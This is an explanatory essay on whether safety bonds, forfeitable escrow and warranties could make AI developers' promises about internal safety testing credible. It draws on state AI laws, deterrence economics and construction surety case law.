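# Safety bonds, escrow and warranties as commitment devices for AI developers

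## Why promises about internal safety work are hard to trust, and what bonds, escrow and warranties add

Developers of advanced AI models make public promises about how they keep those models from causing serious harm. Most of the work behind these promises happens inside the company, where outsiders can rarely check it. Safety bonds, forfeitable escrow and warranties let a developer stake money on such a promise, so that breaking it has a definite cost. Builders, mining companies and sellers of goods have long used such instruments, but for AI safety they are still mostly a proposal.

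### What developers promise

A developer usually sets out its promises in a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangers the company tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Three of the best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

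The central device in these documents is the if-then commitment, a promise that certain protections will be in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, gives the example of a model that can coach a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions holds the model back. Such abilities are no longer a remote prospect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off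 early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed.

A developer that never tests its model, or tests it lazily, may never trigger the "then" part of its if-then commitment. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it under different prompts, after further training or with extra tools, so a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. The Carnegie primer therefore recommends that testers try seriously to get the model's best possible performance, which takes experienced researchers and time.

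The running example is an invented developer that promises to run every dangerous-capability test in its framework, at full effort, before each release. Skipping the tests would bring the next release forward by four weeks, which is worth $400 million to the company.

### Why outsiders cannot check

The hypothetical developer's promise is a process claim, a statement about what a company does internally. An outcome claim is about how a product behaves or what harm it causes, which outsiders can observe. For example, anyone with an account can try to make a chatbot give dangerous advice, but nobody outside the company can see whether its staff ran a test in March. If a model turns out harmless, that doesn't show that the company kept its promise, since an untested model may well turn out harmless too.

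The staff who would have run the tests know whether they were done properly. But their knowledge doesn't make the fact verifiable, meaning that someone can prove it to a third party such as a court. If a developer skips a test, an investigator could find the gap in its records. Low effort is much harder to prove, because the records show that a test took place and may contain little evidence of how hard anyone tried. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, makes a related point in its case for strict liability, which would hold developers responsible for harm without proof of fault: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." A broken testing promise is even harder to pursue, because it may not have harmed anyone.

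Developers also hold most of the roles in judging their own safety work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes laboratories as defining what safety means, evaluating whether they have met their own standards and interpreting the results. For example, Anthropic's public summary of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments (2026, last updated in July) is informative and perhaps entirely accurate, but Anthropic is reporting on its own promises. Outside review does exist, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes provisions on choosing external reviewers and giving them access. Still, commercial pressure works against compliance. One argument for internal audit in the literature on frameworks is that pausing development costs so much that developers have strong reasons to comply only superficially.

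### How well companies kept an earlier set of promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), the security of model weights and public reporting, among other things, but included no penalties for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They searched the companies' public documents up to December 31, 2024, for evidence on each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The full team settled the rest by discussion.

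The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The study measures how far outsiders could confirm that the companies kept their promises. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept its promise, and on most points the companies had never promised to publish one. A company that scored zero on an indicator may therefore still have kept its word on that point.

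The scores fit the difference between process and outcome claims reasonably well. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, which is almost entirely an internal matter, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results; the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of red-teaming across all the risk areas in the commitment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may weaken its security arrangements by publishing them, which is a legitimate reason for some of the silence. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

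Companies can also change a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems in which a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* charges that all three leading developers retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them within two years. That is an advocacy group's judgment, and disputes over particular cases depend on the wording of each company's framework.

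### The three instruments

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or significantly costly. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. By this definition, a published framework that a developer can abandon at little cost is a weak commitment. A commitment device is an arrangement, made in advance, that makes breaking a promise costly.

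A performance bond guarantees that a set sum will be available, or that someone will complete the work, if the promised performance fails. The issuer, called a surety, pays the beneficiary's valid claims and then recovers the money from the party that failed. In forfeitable escrow, the developer deposits its own money with a neutral holder and loses it if it breaches a stated condition. A warranty is a contractual promise to a customer that a statement is true, with a remedy if it is not.

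| Instrument | Who puts up the money | Who can claim it | When it is returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | The surety, for a fee; the developer must repay any claim | The beneficiary in the bond, such as a client or a regulator | The surety's duty ends once the developer has performed; the developer gets back any collateral but not the fee |
| Forfeitable escrow | The developer, in advance | Whoever the escrow agreement designates, such as a regulator or a public fund | On an agreed date or event, if no breach has occurred |
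| Warranty | The developer, usually only after a successful claim | The customer who holds the contract | Usually no deposit to return; the exposure ends when the warranty period runs out |

All three have the same working parts. In an escrow version of the standing example, the *promise* is to run every test at full effort before release. The *trigger* is the event, as the contract words it, that costs the developer its money. "The developer released a model without completing the tests" is one possible wording and "an auditor reports that the tests were incomplete" is another, and they can come apart if the auditor makes a mistake. The *adjudicator* is the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred: an auditor, an arbitrator, a court. The *sum* is the amount at stake, and the *beneficiary* is whoever is entitled to it. *Release* is the condition on which the developer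 gets its money back, say a year after the model comes out with no finding against it. (A warranty without a deposit has release in a thinner sense, as the end of the period for claims.)

Bonds, escrow and warranties add a financial penalty for breaking a safety promise. Depending on who would receive the money, they can also give someone a reason to look for breaches. To draft the contract, the developer has to decide in advance what would count as a breach. But none of this gives outsiders access to the testing records, and an adjudicator who cannot see inside the company can judge little better than the public whether the developer kept its promise.

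These devices are easy to confuse with fines and liability insurance. The state sets a fine and must pursue it after the event, whereas a developer accepts the sum and terms of a bond before anything has gone wrong. Liability insurance pays for harm to others and leaves much of the loss with the insurer, while a surety that pays out on a bond claims the money back from the developer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a market for AI insurance that is emerging even as some insurers exclude AI risks.

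### What already stands behind developers' promises

Developers' promises have some legal force in late 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), places the heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. So if the invented developer falls under the act and skips its tests, it violates the law even if the model harms nobody.

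The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The developer would have to commit 400 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the fines to match its $400 million gain. A public finding that it had lied might well hurt it more than the fine, but that harm is uncertain and the act does not set it.

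SB 53 also lets a developer change its safety framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On its face, this would allow the hypothetical developer to drop some tests, release the model and publish the change afterwards. A bond or escrow contract could prevent this by fixing the terms for its whole duration. The act does help with verification by protecting employees responsible for assessing critical risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General. Their reports can help prove facts known to insiders.

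New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, neither yet in force:

| State | Maximum civil penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

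New York's legislature cut the RAISE Act's fines from $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and the governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) covers the delayed duties. Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit of developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). For process claims, the audit may matter more than the fines because it lets an outsider examine the records.

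Two older bodies of federal law also cover false safety claims. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, roughly those likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. A false claim such as "We test every model before release" could qualify. The commission can order a company to stop, but a first offense under Section 5 alone generally carries no civil penalty. Securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements that cost them money. It now bears directly on at least one leading developer, Anthropic, which began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). Before that, it filed a registration statement with more than 90 pages of risk disclosures (Law360, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). The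 sums in such suits can be far larger than SB 53's fines, but they go to shareholders, who have little to sue over if a skipped test never moves the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else.

### Whether anyone has posted a bond

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have posted a forfeitable bond or escrow deposit behind its safety framework. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined disaster occurs, and predicts that they would push developers toward tougher safety standards. However, investors would bear the loss instead of the developer, and a disaster would trigger it, not a skipped test. Governments have not asked for deposits either. SB 53 does not require them,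 and the recommendations that the Governor of California announced on November 18 (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026) center on state-set standards, independent testing throughout development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

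## When money at stake makes a promise believable

How much a developer has to stake depends on what it would gain by breaking its promise and how likely it is to lose the money if it does. Economists worked out the rule decades ago for police officers, shopkeepers and buyers of industrial parts. In this rule, B is the sum at stake, g is the gain from breaking the promise, p is the chance that the developer forfeits the sum after a breach, and q is the chance of wrongful forfeiture, where it loses the sum despite keeping its promise. The developer's figures below are invented and only illustrate how these quantities interact.

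### The condition

Suppose the developer in the running example has posted a bond and must now choose whether to run its tests. If it runs them, it may still lose the money, perhaps because an auditor misreads a patchy log, so its expected loss is qB. If it skips them, it gains g and expects to lose pB. A developer that cares only about expected money therefore keeps its promise when

−qB ≥ g − pB

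and adding pB to both sides gives

(p − q)B ≥ g.

The bond B must be at least g / (p − q), where g is the developer's gain from skipping the tests, p is the chance that the adjudicator catches a breach, and q is the chance that it wrongly penalizes an honest developer. If g is $400 million, p is 0.2 and q is 0.02, the bond must be at least $400 million / 0.18, or about $2.2 billion.

That bond costs even an honest developer money. The developer's expected loss from wrongful forfeiture is 2% of $2.2 billion, or $44 million. The developer also loses the use of the money, which could have bought chips or paid staff. If money in escrow earns five percentage points a year less than the company could earn elsewhere, locking up $2.2 billion costs about $111 million a year. The developer pays this whether or not it keeps its promise, so the lock-up cost is not in the inequality, but it does affect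 whether the developer posts the bond at all.

| p | q | Smallest B that works | Expected wrongful loss | Cost of locking up B for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | $2.2 billion | $44 million | $111 million |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | $690 million | $14 million | $34 million |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | $4 billion | $400 million | $200 million |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | No sum works | – | – |

Better detection makes the bond much cheaper for an honest developer. When the probability of detection, p, rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the yearly cost of the bond falls from about $156 million to $48 million. The developer could spend up to $107 million a year on letting an auditor into the building and still save money.

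If p equals q, the left side of the inequality is zero no matter how large B is. This could easily happen with the "full effort" part of the promise. An adjudicator who cannot tell a thorough test from a lazy one will rule against thorough and lazy developers equally often, so a bigger bond would only cost the thorough developers more.

If B were $1 million, California's maximum fine, and the chances of detection and error stayed the same, skipping the tests would cost the developer only $180,000 on average.

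### Why a developer would post the bond

An honest developer, meaning one that would run the tests with or without a bond, gains from posting one only if being believed has some value V to it, such as a government contract, cheaper insurance or lighter regulation. Let r be the cost of locking up each dollar until release. The honest developer will post voluntarily if V ≥ (q + r)B, which in the example means V must be at least $156 million for a one-year deposit.

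*Resourced Authority* (2026), which models the governance of AI agents after release, describes one way to put money at stake. The company that deploys an agent posts a bond, and the scheme destroys part of it if the agent causes verified harm. To make joining worthwhile, the scheme caps the company's liability at the value of the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorized limits. Outside those limits, liability has no cap. However, the company loses bond money only when the agent causes harm, so skipping a test does not by itself trigger a loss.

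A developer that intends to skip its tests might post the bond as a bluff. It would collect V, pay the lock-up cost and expect to lose pB. If it doesn't post, it can still skip the tests and gain g, so the bluff pays only when V is greater than (p + r)B. The bond therefore separates honest developers from bluffers when

(q + r)B ≤ V < (p + r)B.

If V is $300 million, any bond between about $1.2 billion and $4.3 billion meets this condition. With a smaller bond the bluffers post too, and with a larger one the honest developers stay away. When p equals q, the two ends of the range meet, and posting the bond reveals nothing. (Models of product warranties as signals of quality rest on similar logic.)

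Posting a $1.5 billion bond would separate developers that intend to keep their promise from those that don't, but the bond would be too small to hold an honest developer to its promise if it later changed its mind. If a rival announced a launch date and the honest developer began to waver, breaking the promise would cost it $270 million in expectation and gain it $400 million.

The signal can also mislead. A small honest developer that pays 15% a year for capital would face a cost of about $378 million on the $2.2 billion bond, which is more than V, so it would decline to post. Outsiders might then think it was bluffing, when it declined only because its capital was too expensive. If the law required every developer to post a bond, posting would reveal nothing about the developer, though the bond could still deter.

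*Commitments by Hostage Posting* surveys research on pledges in the "trust game", in which one player decides whether to rely on another who could abuse that trust. According to the survey, a pledge can bind the player who posts it, signal that the player is trustworthy, and, if forfeited, repay some of what the trusting player lost. The survey also discusses the cost of arranging the pledge, which would add to the cost of locking up the money.

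### Where the reasoning comes from

The employment version goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They studied enforcers, such as police officers, who can take bribes. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017) sets out their formula. An enforcer who gets caught loses the job and must work elsewhere at the ordinary wage. To deter a bribe, the job must pay a premium over that wage of at least (1 − p)/p times the bribe, where p is the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in five, deterring a $400 bribe takes a premium of $1,600. Such premiums would make these jobs a windfall, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the jobs for the value of the premium, with the purchase price working as a bond.

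For the developer, this formula gives $1.6 billion, while the condition above gives $2 billion if q is zero. The $400 million difference is the gain itself, because Becker and Stigler's enforcer loses the bribe when caught, whereas a developer that released its model four weeks early keeps the revenue. A contract could remove this difference by making the developer hand over its gain along with the bond. With q back at 0.02, the necessary bond would then fall from $2.2 billion to about $1.8 billion.

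If no innocent enforcer ever loses a bond, the cheapest policy in the model is an enormous bond with hardly any checks, because checks cost money and a large bond costs society nothing. But Olken points out that a state that sold jobs at high prices would be tempted to fire people without cause, so in practice the best p is not zero.

Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, asked whether an employer could get the same effect by holding back part of each year's pay until retirement. It can't, at least at market wages, because the retained pay starts at nothing and workers will shirk until it has grown large enough. A bond paid on the first day deters them from the start. The paper's model assumes that employers never dismiss an innocent worker, which sets q to zero. Similarly, if an AI developer filled an escrow account gradually from its revenue,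 the developer's earliest releases would have the least money securing them.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, study sellers whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy. They leave out courts and assume that every customer learns of any cheating at once and permanently stops buying. This threat does not keep a seller honest at the ordinary competitive price, because the seller earns only a normal return and so loses nothing when customers leave. Customers therefore have to pay a premium, and the present value of all future premiums must exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Competition then pushes sellers to sink those extra profits into advertising, signs and other assets that become worthless if the seller loses its reputation. Klein and Leffler compare these assets to collateral.

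Reputation can act as an implicit bond, which a company can lose even without a contract. To match the $2.2 billion bond, the developer's reputation would have to bring in about $111 million in extra profit every year indefinitely, assuming 5% interest. Locking up the bond would cost the same amount each year, because that extra profit equals the normal return on the collateral.

Two of Klein and Leffler's assumptions are hard to carry over to safety testing. They assume customers discover poor quality by using the product, but users of an untested model may never notice anything wrong. They also show that the mechanism fails if everyone knows when the seller will stop trading. Customers won't pay a premium in the final period because they expect the seller to cheat, so the seller has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and so on back to the start. The premium can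 survive if customers know only that trading will end at some point. A developer that believed one particular model would permanently settle the competition would be close to having a known final period.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, added the idea of a "hostage", something of value that one side of a deal pledges to support the exchange. To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose a supplier spends $10 on tooling that is useless for any other order, and can then make a part for $30. The buyer learns only later what the part is worth to it, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $100. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge $50 to break even, and the buyer cancels whenever the part is worth less than that. Parts worth between $30 and $50 to the buyer therefore never get made, even though they are worth more than the $30 it would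 take to make them. If the buyer instead pledges $10, which the supplier keeps on cancellation, the supplier breaks even at a price of $40. The buyer now cancels only when the part is worth less than $30, and its average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50.

So a pledge can benefit the side that makes it, because the other side offers better terms in return. The pledge in this example only has to equal the supplier's loss, because both sides can see a cancellation when it happens (p = 1 and q = 0). A developer's bond has to be several times its gain because a skipped test is much harder to see than a refused delivery.

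### The premises of the argument

The case for bonding a safety promise rests on five premises:

1. The parties can write down what the developer promises.
2. An adjudicator can sometimes prove a breach, and finds against developers that broke the promise more often than against those that kept it.
3. The sum is large compared with the gain from a breach.
4. Whoever receives or controls the money is honest.
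5. The developer cares about losing it.

If all five conditions hold, a developer that has posted its bond does better by keeping its promise, so outsiders have a reason to believe the promise without seeing inside the company. Each condition is open to doubt.

### Writing the promise down and proving a breach

A contract can easily list the tests and require a dated record of each, but "full effort" is harder to define. Klein and Leffler expect written contracts with legal penalties to be the cheaper solution when the parties can specify quality at low cost and a third party can measure it. They expect reputation to matter more for qualities like the taste of a hamburger. A bond on the list of tests alone would still have some value, but it would also give the developer a reason to run them all quickly and badly.

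Masten (2021), in *Adaptation, adjudication, and private ordering*, explains that Williamson rejected the usual assumption that courts "work well". Judges seldom know enough of the details to fill the gaps in a complicated contract, and either side can exploit this to evade its duties or force a renegotiation.

Olken's field experiment on road building in Indonesian villages gives some idea of how much outside checking affects p. He raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in some villages and told the officials there in advance. His team then took core samples of the finished roads, surveyed local prices and interviewed workers to compare what the villages had spent with what they reported. About 28% of reported spending was missing in villages without the extra audits, compared with 19% in villages with them.

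Even when audits were certain, then, most of the theft remained. Olken's best explanation is that a guaranteed audit doesn't guarantee punishment. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly faults of procedure, such as missing receipts or informal bidding, which don't prove that anyone stole. The audits also seem to have shifted some of the corruption into hiring, which the auditors did not examine. They raised the chance that relatives of the project's head got paid work by about 14 percentage points relative to other villagers. An auditor of safety tests could well find plenty of untidy records but little proof that anyone held back effort. In the formula, p is the chance of forfeiture, which may be far lower than the chance of an audit.

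Olken also presents evidence from Argentina on whether a stake works without detection. Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied a crackdown on corruption in public hospitals in Buenos Aires by comparing the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when monitoring was heaviest, and then partly recovered as it eased. In this later phase, hospitals whose purchasing officers earned more, and so had more to lose, paid lower prices, but pay had no detectable effect before the crackdown or at its peak. This is roughly what the inequality predicts, since the risk of losing a valuable job doesn't deter corruption if nobody is checking, and even a small stake may be enough if checking is very heavy.

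### Making the sum large enough

A gain of $400 million for four weeks is modest in a race to build the most capable model. If a developer expected to make $50 billion by winning, the bond would have to be about $278 billion, and locking it up would cost nearly $14 billion a year. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether the United States could show that it was holding back on AI by placing resources in escrow. A large enough amount would in principle make the commitment credible, but the expected economic and military gains from powerful AI are so large that any politically feasible amount may do little to change the country's choice. A company has less to gain than a state, but it can also raise less money. I think this objection is decisive for the few releases that a developer believes its future depends on, and much weaker for ordinary ones.

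The bond does not have to deter the developer on its own, though. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* extends Klein and Leffler's model to show that a legal penalty too small to prevent fraud alone can be enough when the seller also has profits to lose. If the finding that forfeits the bond also costs the developer $1.5 billion in business, the bond can shrink from $2.2 billion to about $720 million. The smaller bond is enough only if the finding becomes public.

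Raising the bond, B, may also lower p, the chance that a breach is detected. A developer with more to lose has a stronger reason to hide a breach by keeping thinner records, discouraging staff from reporting or pressuring the auditor. Suppose that doubling the bond to $4.4 billion halves the chance of detection to 0.1. The expected penalty for a breach, net of the expected loss that honest developers bear anyway, falls from $400 million to about $356 million. Skipping the tests becomes profitable again, even though the larger bond is more expensive.

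Adjudicators may also hesitate to impose large penalties. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why companies spend so much on monitoring staff when the simplest theory recommends large bonds and little monitoring. They suspect the main reason is reluctance to impose punishments that seem out of proportion to the offense. The people in charge of discipline tend not to apply such punishments, which can also damage relations with innocent workers. An auditor who knew that one adverse report would cost a company $2.2 billion might likewise give the company the benefit of the doubt.

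Contract law also limits how large a bond can be. Dickens and colleagues note that American and English courts refuse to enforce a contract term that sets damages well above the loss from the breach, because they regard it as a penalty. A bond that makes up for a low chance of detection has to be larger than the gain from a breach, but a skipped test may have harmed nobody. A developer that forfeited $2.2 billion under a private contract would therefore have a strong argument for getting it back. A bond required by statute might be easier to enforce, since the doctrine concerns contracts.

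Dickens and colleagues also discuss a problem with forfeiting everything for any offense. If the penalty for a small theft is as heavy as for a large one, it gives a thief no reason to take less. A developer that had missed one test and expected to lose its whole bond would have no financial reason to run the rest. They suggest that the share forfeited could rise with the seriousness of the offense.

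### Who controls the money

A beneficiary that keeps the forfeited money has a reason to claim breaches, even when none occurred, which raises q. Williamson describes the same danger with hostages, where a supplier may contrive a cancellation to keep the pledge. One remedy is a hostage that the giver values highly and the holder does not value. In his illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally should pledge the ugly one. A bond that is destroyed on forfeiture, as in *Resourced Authority*, has the same property.

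Dickens and colleagues doubt that giving forfeited money to a third party fully prevents abuse. Baseball teams fine their players and give the money to charity, so the team gains nothing directly. But whoever can trigger a forfeiture can still use the threat to extract favors. An employer could threaten to send a worker's bond to the Red Cross unless the worker accepted a lower wage. A regulator or rival with power over a developer's bond would have similar leverage. Still, Dickens and colleagues don't think dishonest employers explain why bonds are so rare. If that were the reason, large companies with reputations to protect should be able to collect bigger bonds and pay lower wages, but large companies pay more.

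If the forfeited money is destroyed or given away, nobody profits from uncovering a breach. A contract could pay a modest share to whoever proves a breach and destroy the rest, which would keep some of the incentive to look for breaches while limiting the incentive to fabricate them.

The opposite failure is a holder that never collects. A threat to keep the money is believable only if the holder would carry it out. A government that depended on a developer's models for its own work might prefer to forgive a breach, and a developer that foresaw this would treat p as close to zero.

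### Who feels the loss

The inequality treats the developer as a single decision-maker, but people inside the company decide whether to skip a test. If the company loses its bond, the shareholders bear the loss, while an executive may already have collected a bonus for the early release. *Corporate Heroin* describes a related problem in which chief executives, securities professionals and corporate lawyers who have saved enough to stop caring about their next job tend to behave opportunistically at the end of their careers. Tying part of senior staff's pay to the bond would put some of the loss on the people who make the decision.

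Money may also matter less to a developer that expects advanced AI to transform the economy, or that believes it makes the world safer by staying ahead of less careful rivals. Such a company could be sincere and still think it worthwhile to forfeit a bond.

Timing can also weaken the stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that if the escrow returns the money on a fixed schedule, a government can wait until it has been repaid and then abandon its restraint. A country with powerful AI might even be able to steal the money back. Similarly, a developer that recovers its deposit a year after releasing one model has nothing at stake when it tests the next, unless the contract requires a new deposit before each release.

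## Performance bonds in construction

American builders have guaranteed their work with bonds since 1894, when Congress first required them on federal projects. The industry now has detailed rules on what counts as a default, who has to prove it and who finishes the job.

### The three parties

The Miller Act replaced the 1894 law in 1935. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Bonds of contractors of public buildings or works* (2023), requires a company to provide two bonds before it can receive a federal contract of more than $100,000 to build, alter or repair a public work. (An inflation adjustment raised the working threshold to $150,000 in October 2010.) The performance bond protects the government if the contractor fails to do the work, and the payment bond protects the people who supply labor and materials. The government's contracting officer must be satisfied with the surety and sets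 the amount of the performance bond. *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018) reports that this amount typically equals the full contract price and that the bond mostly costs between 0.5% and 3% of that price.

The contractor buys the bond, but it protects the owner, who commissioned the work. The surety can reclaim what it pays out from the contractor, so the contractor bears the cost of its own failure as long as it can still pay, and the surety bears it otherwise. The owner depends on the surety's finances, and some mining regulators have held bonds from sureties that became too financially weak to pay claims.

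### From a warning to a payment

A widely used standard bond in the United States is the American Institute of Architects' *Document A312* (2010). Under it, an owner that has kept its own side of the contract must take these steps before the surety owes anything:

1. The owner notifies the contractor and the surety that it is considering declaring a default.
2. The three meet, if the owner or the surety asks for a meeting. The surety has five business days to ask, and the meeting normally takes place within ten business days of its receiving the notice. They can agree to give the contractor a reasonable time to put things right, without the owner giving up its right to declare a default later.
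3. The owner declares a default, terminates the contract and notifies the surety.
4. The owner agrees to pay whatever remains of the contract price to the surety or to a new contractor.

The surety then chooses how to respond. With the owner's consent, it can arrange for the original contractor to finish, often by financing that contractor. It can take over the work itself, or find a replacement contractor and pay the extra cost. It can settle in cash, or deny that it owes anything and leave the owner to sue.

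Suppose a contractor defaults on a $10 million building after the owner has paid $6 million, and a replacement charges $5.5 million to finish. The owner pays the $4 million it still owed, and the surety pays the other $1.5 million plus the owner's extra legal, design and delay costs. The surety's liability cannot exceed the bond amount, unless the surety chose to take over the work itself.

A cap on the bond can leave the project owner with large costs. In 2014 Indiana's finance authority signed a highway contract with a company that had bid 30% less than its closest competitor. By 2017 the authority had terminated the contract, and it paid millions in extra construction costs because the bond was limited, according to a white paper that the trade magazine ENR describes in *Surety Guarantees*.

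An owner that skips a step the bond requires can lose its claim. In June 2020, a Rhode Island court released a surety because the owner had not met the conditions in an A312 bond, according to the law firm newsletter Watt Tieder's *Building Solutions* (2020). The 2010 form, however, excuses a missing first notice unless the surety can show that the omission harmed it. In *AIA A312 Performance Bond*, an article for a surety industry magazine, Veal (2023) calls this section the form's one major shift of risk.

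### When a breach is not a default

The standard American case on this point is *L & A Contracting Co. v. Southern Concrete Services, Inc.* (1994), a decision by the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court about a bridge in Florida. L & A, the main contractor, hired Southern to supply concrete, and Southern bought a performance bond. Southern's deliveries were slow and the quality was poor. In May 1987 L & A wrote that Southern had breached the contract, gave it five days to improve, and sent the surety a copy. Southern improved for a while, and that August L & A told the surety Southern's work was satisfactory. In January 1988, after more trouble, L & A asked the surety to take "the necessary steps to fulfill this contract". The surety did nothing, and Southern finished the job in May.

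The trial court held Southern and the surety liable for $642,269. The appeals court upheld the award against Southern but ruled that the surety owed nothing. The bond made the surety liable only if Southern was in default and L & A had declared it in default. The court defined a default as a material breach, or a series of them, serious enough to justify ending the contract. It also held that a declaration must be "clear, direct, and unequivocal", and neither of L & A's letters to the surety contained the word "default". The lack of a declaration was enough to clear the surety, so the court did not decide whether Southern's failures were serious enough to count as a default.

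The court reasoned that contractors on large projects complain to each other constantly, mostly to get better work out of each other. It also reasoned that a surety has to know exactly when a default occurs, because interfering before one risks a lawsuit from its own customer, and after one it has immediate duties to the owner. Other courts have followed the ruling, including one described in Wright, Constable & Skeen's *Surety Case Law Note*.

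### Bonds that pay on demand

A312 is a conditional bond, so the owner must establish a default to get paid. If the surety disagrees, the owner may have to go to court. *Security for Contract Performance* (2010) repeats a common complaint that such a bond is "just a license to sue", and argues that much of the world has moved to instruments that pay regardless of the underlying dispute. Under an on-demand bond, the owner makes a claim, the bank pays, and any argument about who was at fault comes afterwards.

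The Court of Appeal case *Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978) shows how harsh on-demand guarantees can be. An English company agreed to build greenhouses in Libya for £502,030, and its customer, a Libyan state enterprise, required a guarantee of 10% of the price. Barclays promised to pay a Libyan state bank £50,203 "on demand without proof or conditions", the Libyan bank gave its own guarantee to the customer, and the English company promised to reimburse Barclays. The customer was supposed to open a confirmed letter of credit, a bank's binding promise to pay the company, but never did. The company withdrew from the contract, and the customer claimed the £50,203 anyway.

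On the known facts, the English company had not defaulted, but the court still refused to stop Barclays from paying. Lord Denning, the presiding judge, compared the guarantee to a letter of credit, which a bank must honor regardless of any dispute between the buyer and seller. The only exception was clear fraud that the bank knew about. Lord Justice Browne assumed for the sake of argument that the customer had broken the contract, but thought this fell far short of proving fraud, since the customer might honestly dispute what it had agreed to.

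The exception is hard to use because banks rarely know whether a claim is honest. In another English case, which the ICC (International Chamber of Commerce) summarizes, a guarantor argued that a claim was abusive because the contractor had already done the work. The courts ordered it to pay because there was too little evidence of fraud.

Lord Denning accepted that customers could claim over trivial breaches or breaches that never happened. He said a wise supplier would allow for this in its price. The English company could in theory sue to recover its money, but the contract sent disputes to the Libyan courts, and the court heard that suing there was not practicable. A "pay now, argue later" rule protects the party that pays only if it can later bring its claim in a fair forum.

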